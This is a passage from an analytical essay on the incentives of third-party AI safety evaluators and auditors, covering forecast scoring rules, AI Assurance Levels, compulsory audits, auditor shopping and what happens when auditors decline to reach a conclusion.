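Suppose an evaluator is penalized by the squared error of its forecast and privately believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening. If it reports 10%, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The expected penalty rises to 0.25 if it reports 50% to be safe, and to 0.10 if it reports 0% to please the developer, so it does best by reporting what it believes. Readers can then decide for themselves how much worse a false clearance is than a false alarm, so the evaluator's threshold matters less.

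The example also shows a weakness of this rule, which barely penalises false reassurance about a small risk. The difference between 0.09 and 0.10 would not deter an evaluator that stood to lose a contract. A logarithmic score protects better against extreme reassurance, because an evaluator that calls an event impossible receives an unlimited penalty if it happens. The evidence for scoring in general is encouraging but indirect. Accountability for results improved accuracy in the geopolitical forecasting tournament, but forecasters there had many questions with clear answers.

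AI evaluators could create more such questions by forecasting outcomes that will be known soon, whether or not anyone releases a model. They could predict a model's score on a test that nobody has run yet, or what a second team with better access will conclude. Their forecasts would also need to be more exact. METR said that a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, which is too vague to score. It could instead give a range that it thinks is 80% likely to contain the true figure, and that forecast could be scored once someone had measured the figure well enough.

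Someone independent would have to choose the questions, because evaluators could otherwise improve their scores by choosing easy ones. Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' work. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Investigating only disasters would push evaluators towards strictness, as congressional hearings once pushed the FDA, so such a body would also need to examine a sample of refusals and warnings.

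### Assurance levels and compulsory audits

The reliability of a favourable verdict depends on what the evaluator saw. With a cost ratio of 3, unsafe systems make up 9.8% of those an evaluator clears when d′ is 0.5, and 3.7% when d′ is 2. A reader who sees only the word "cleared" cannot tell which figure applies. Brundage and colleagues would solve this by attaching one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to each audit.

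At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly describes the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company. Auditors take still less for granted at higher levels, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

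METR's acceleration assessment shows why a single AAL number may not be enough. METR had far more private information than a typical evaluator, which fits AAL-2, but most of it came from Anthropic's own records and staff, and the assessment covered only one question. The number also would not indicate whether readers could check the result.

Assurance levels should make abstaining less attractive. An evaluator with poor access could give a limited verdict at AAL-1 and face less blame if that verdict later proved wrong, because it had claimed less. Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to expire when those assumptions fail, so that an evaluator would not have to answer for a model that the company changed after the test. The same features could protect an overly cautious evaluator that always claimed the lowest level,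 so audits would have to report what access the evaluator requested.

An evaluator that expects less blame for a low-level clearance will lower its threshold and clear more systems, safe and unsafe. That does little harm if readers treat such a clearance as weak evidence, but a developer might mention the clearance in a launch announcement and leave out the level. Nobody has tested how readers respond to assurance levels in AI. Investors learned to discount credit downgrades after Dodd-Frank, so professional readers, at least, can adjust when verdicts become less informative.

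Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Developers that expect a bad verdict will no longer be able to avoid an audit by not asking for one, a problem that better access and scoring do not address. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the statute, and documents and interviews are likely to settle that more often than they settle whether a model is safe. A company could comply with every requirement and still release a dangerous model, so a clean compliance audit does not show that its models are safe.

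Compulsory audits should make lenient auditors somewhat stricter, because a company that dislikes one auditor's report has to hire another rather than skip the audit. This has little effect if the company can find a more lenient auditor. Audits were compulsory in Gujarat, but false reports remained common except where the researchers had introduced random assignment, central payment and their other changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

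A compulsory audit also needs a rule for auditors who can't reach a conclusion. If a developer could meet its obligation with a report that had no conclusion, abstaining would be the safest choice for the auditor and convenient for a developer with something to hide. The SEC largely prevents this among listed companies by refusing to accept accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion.
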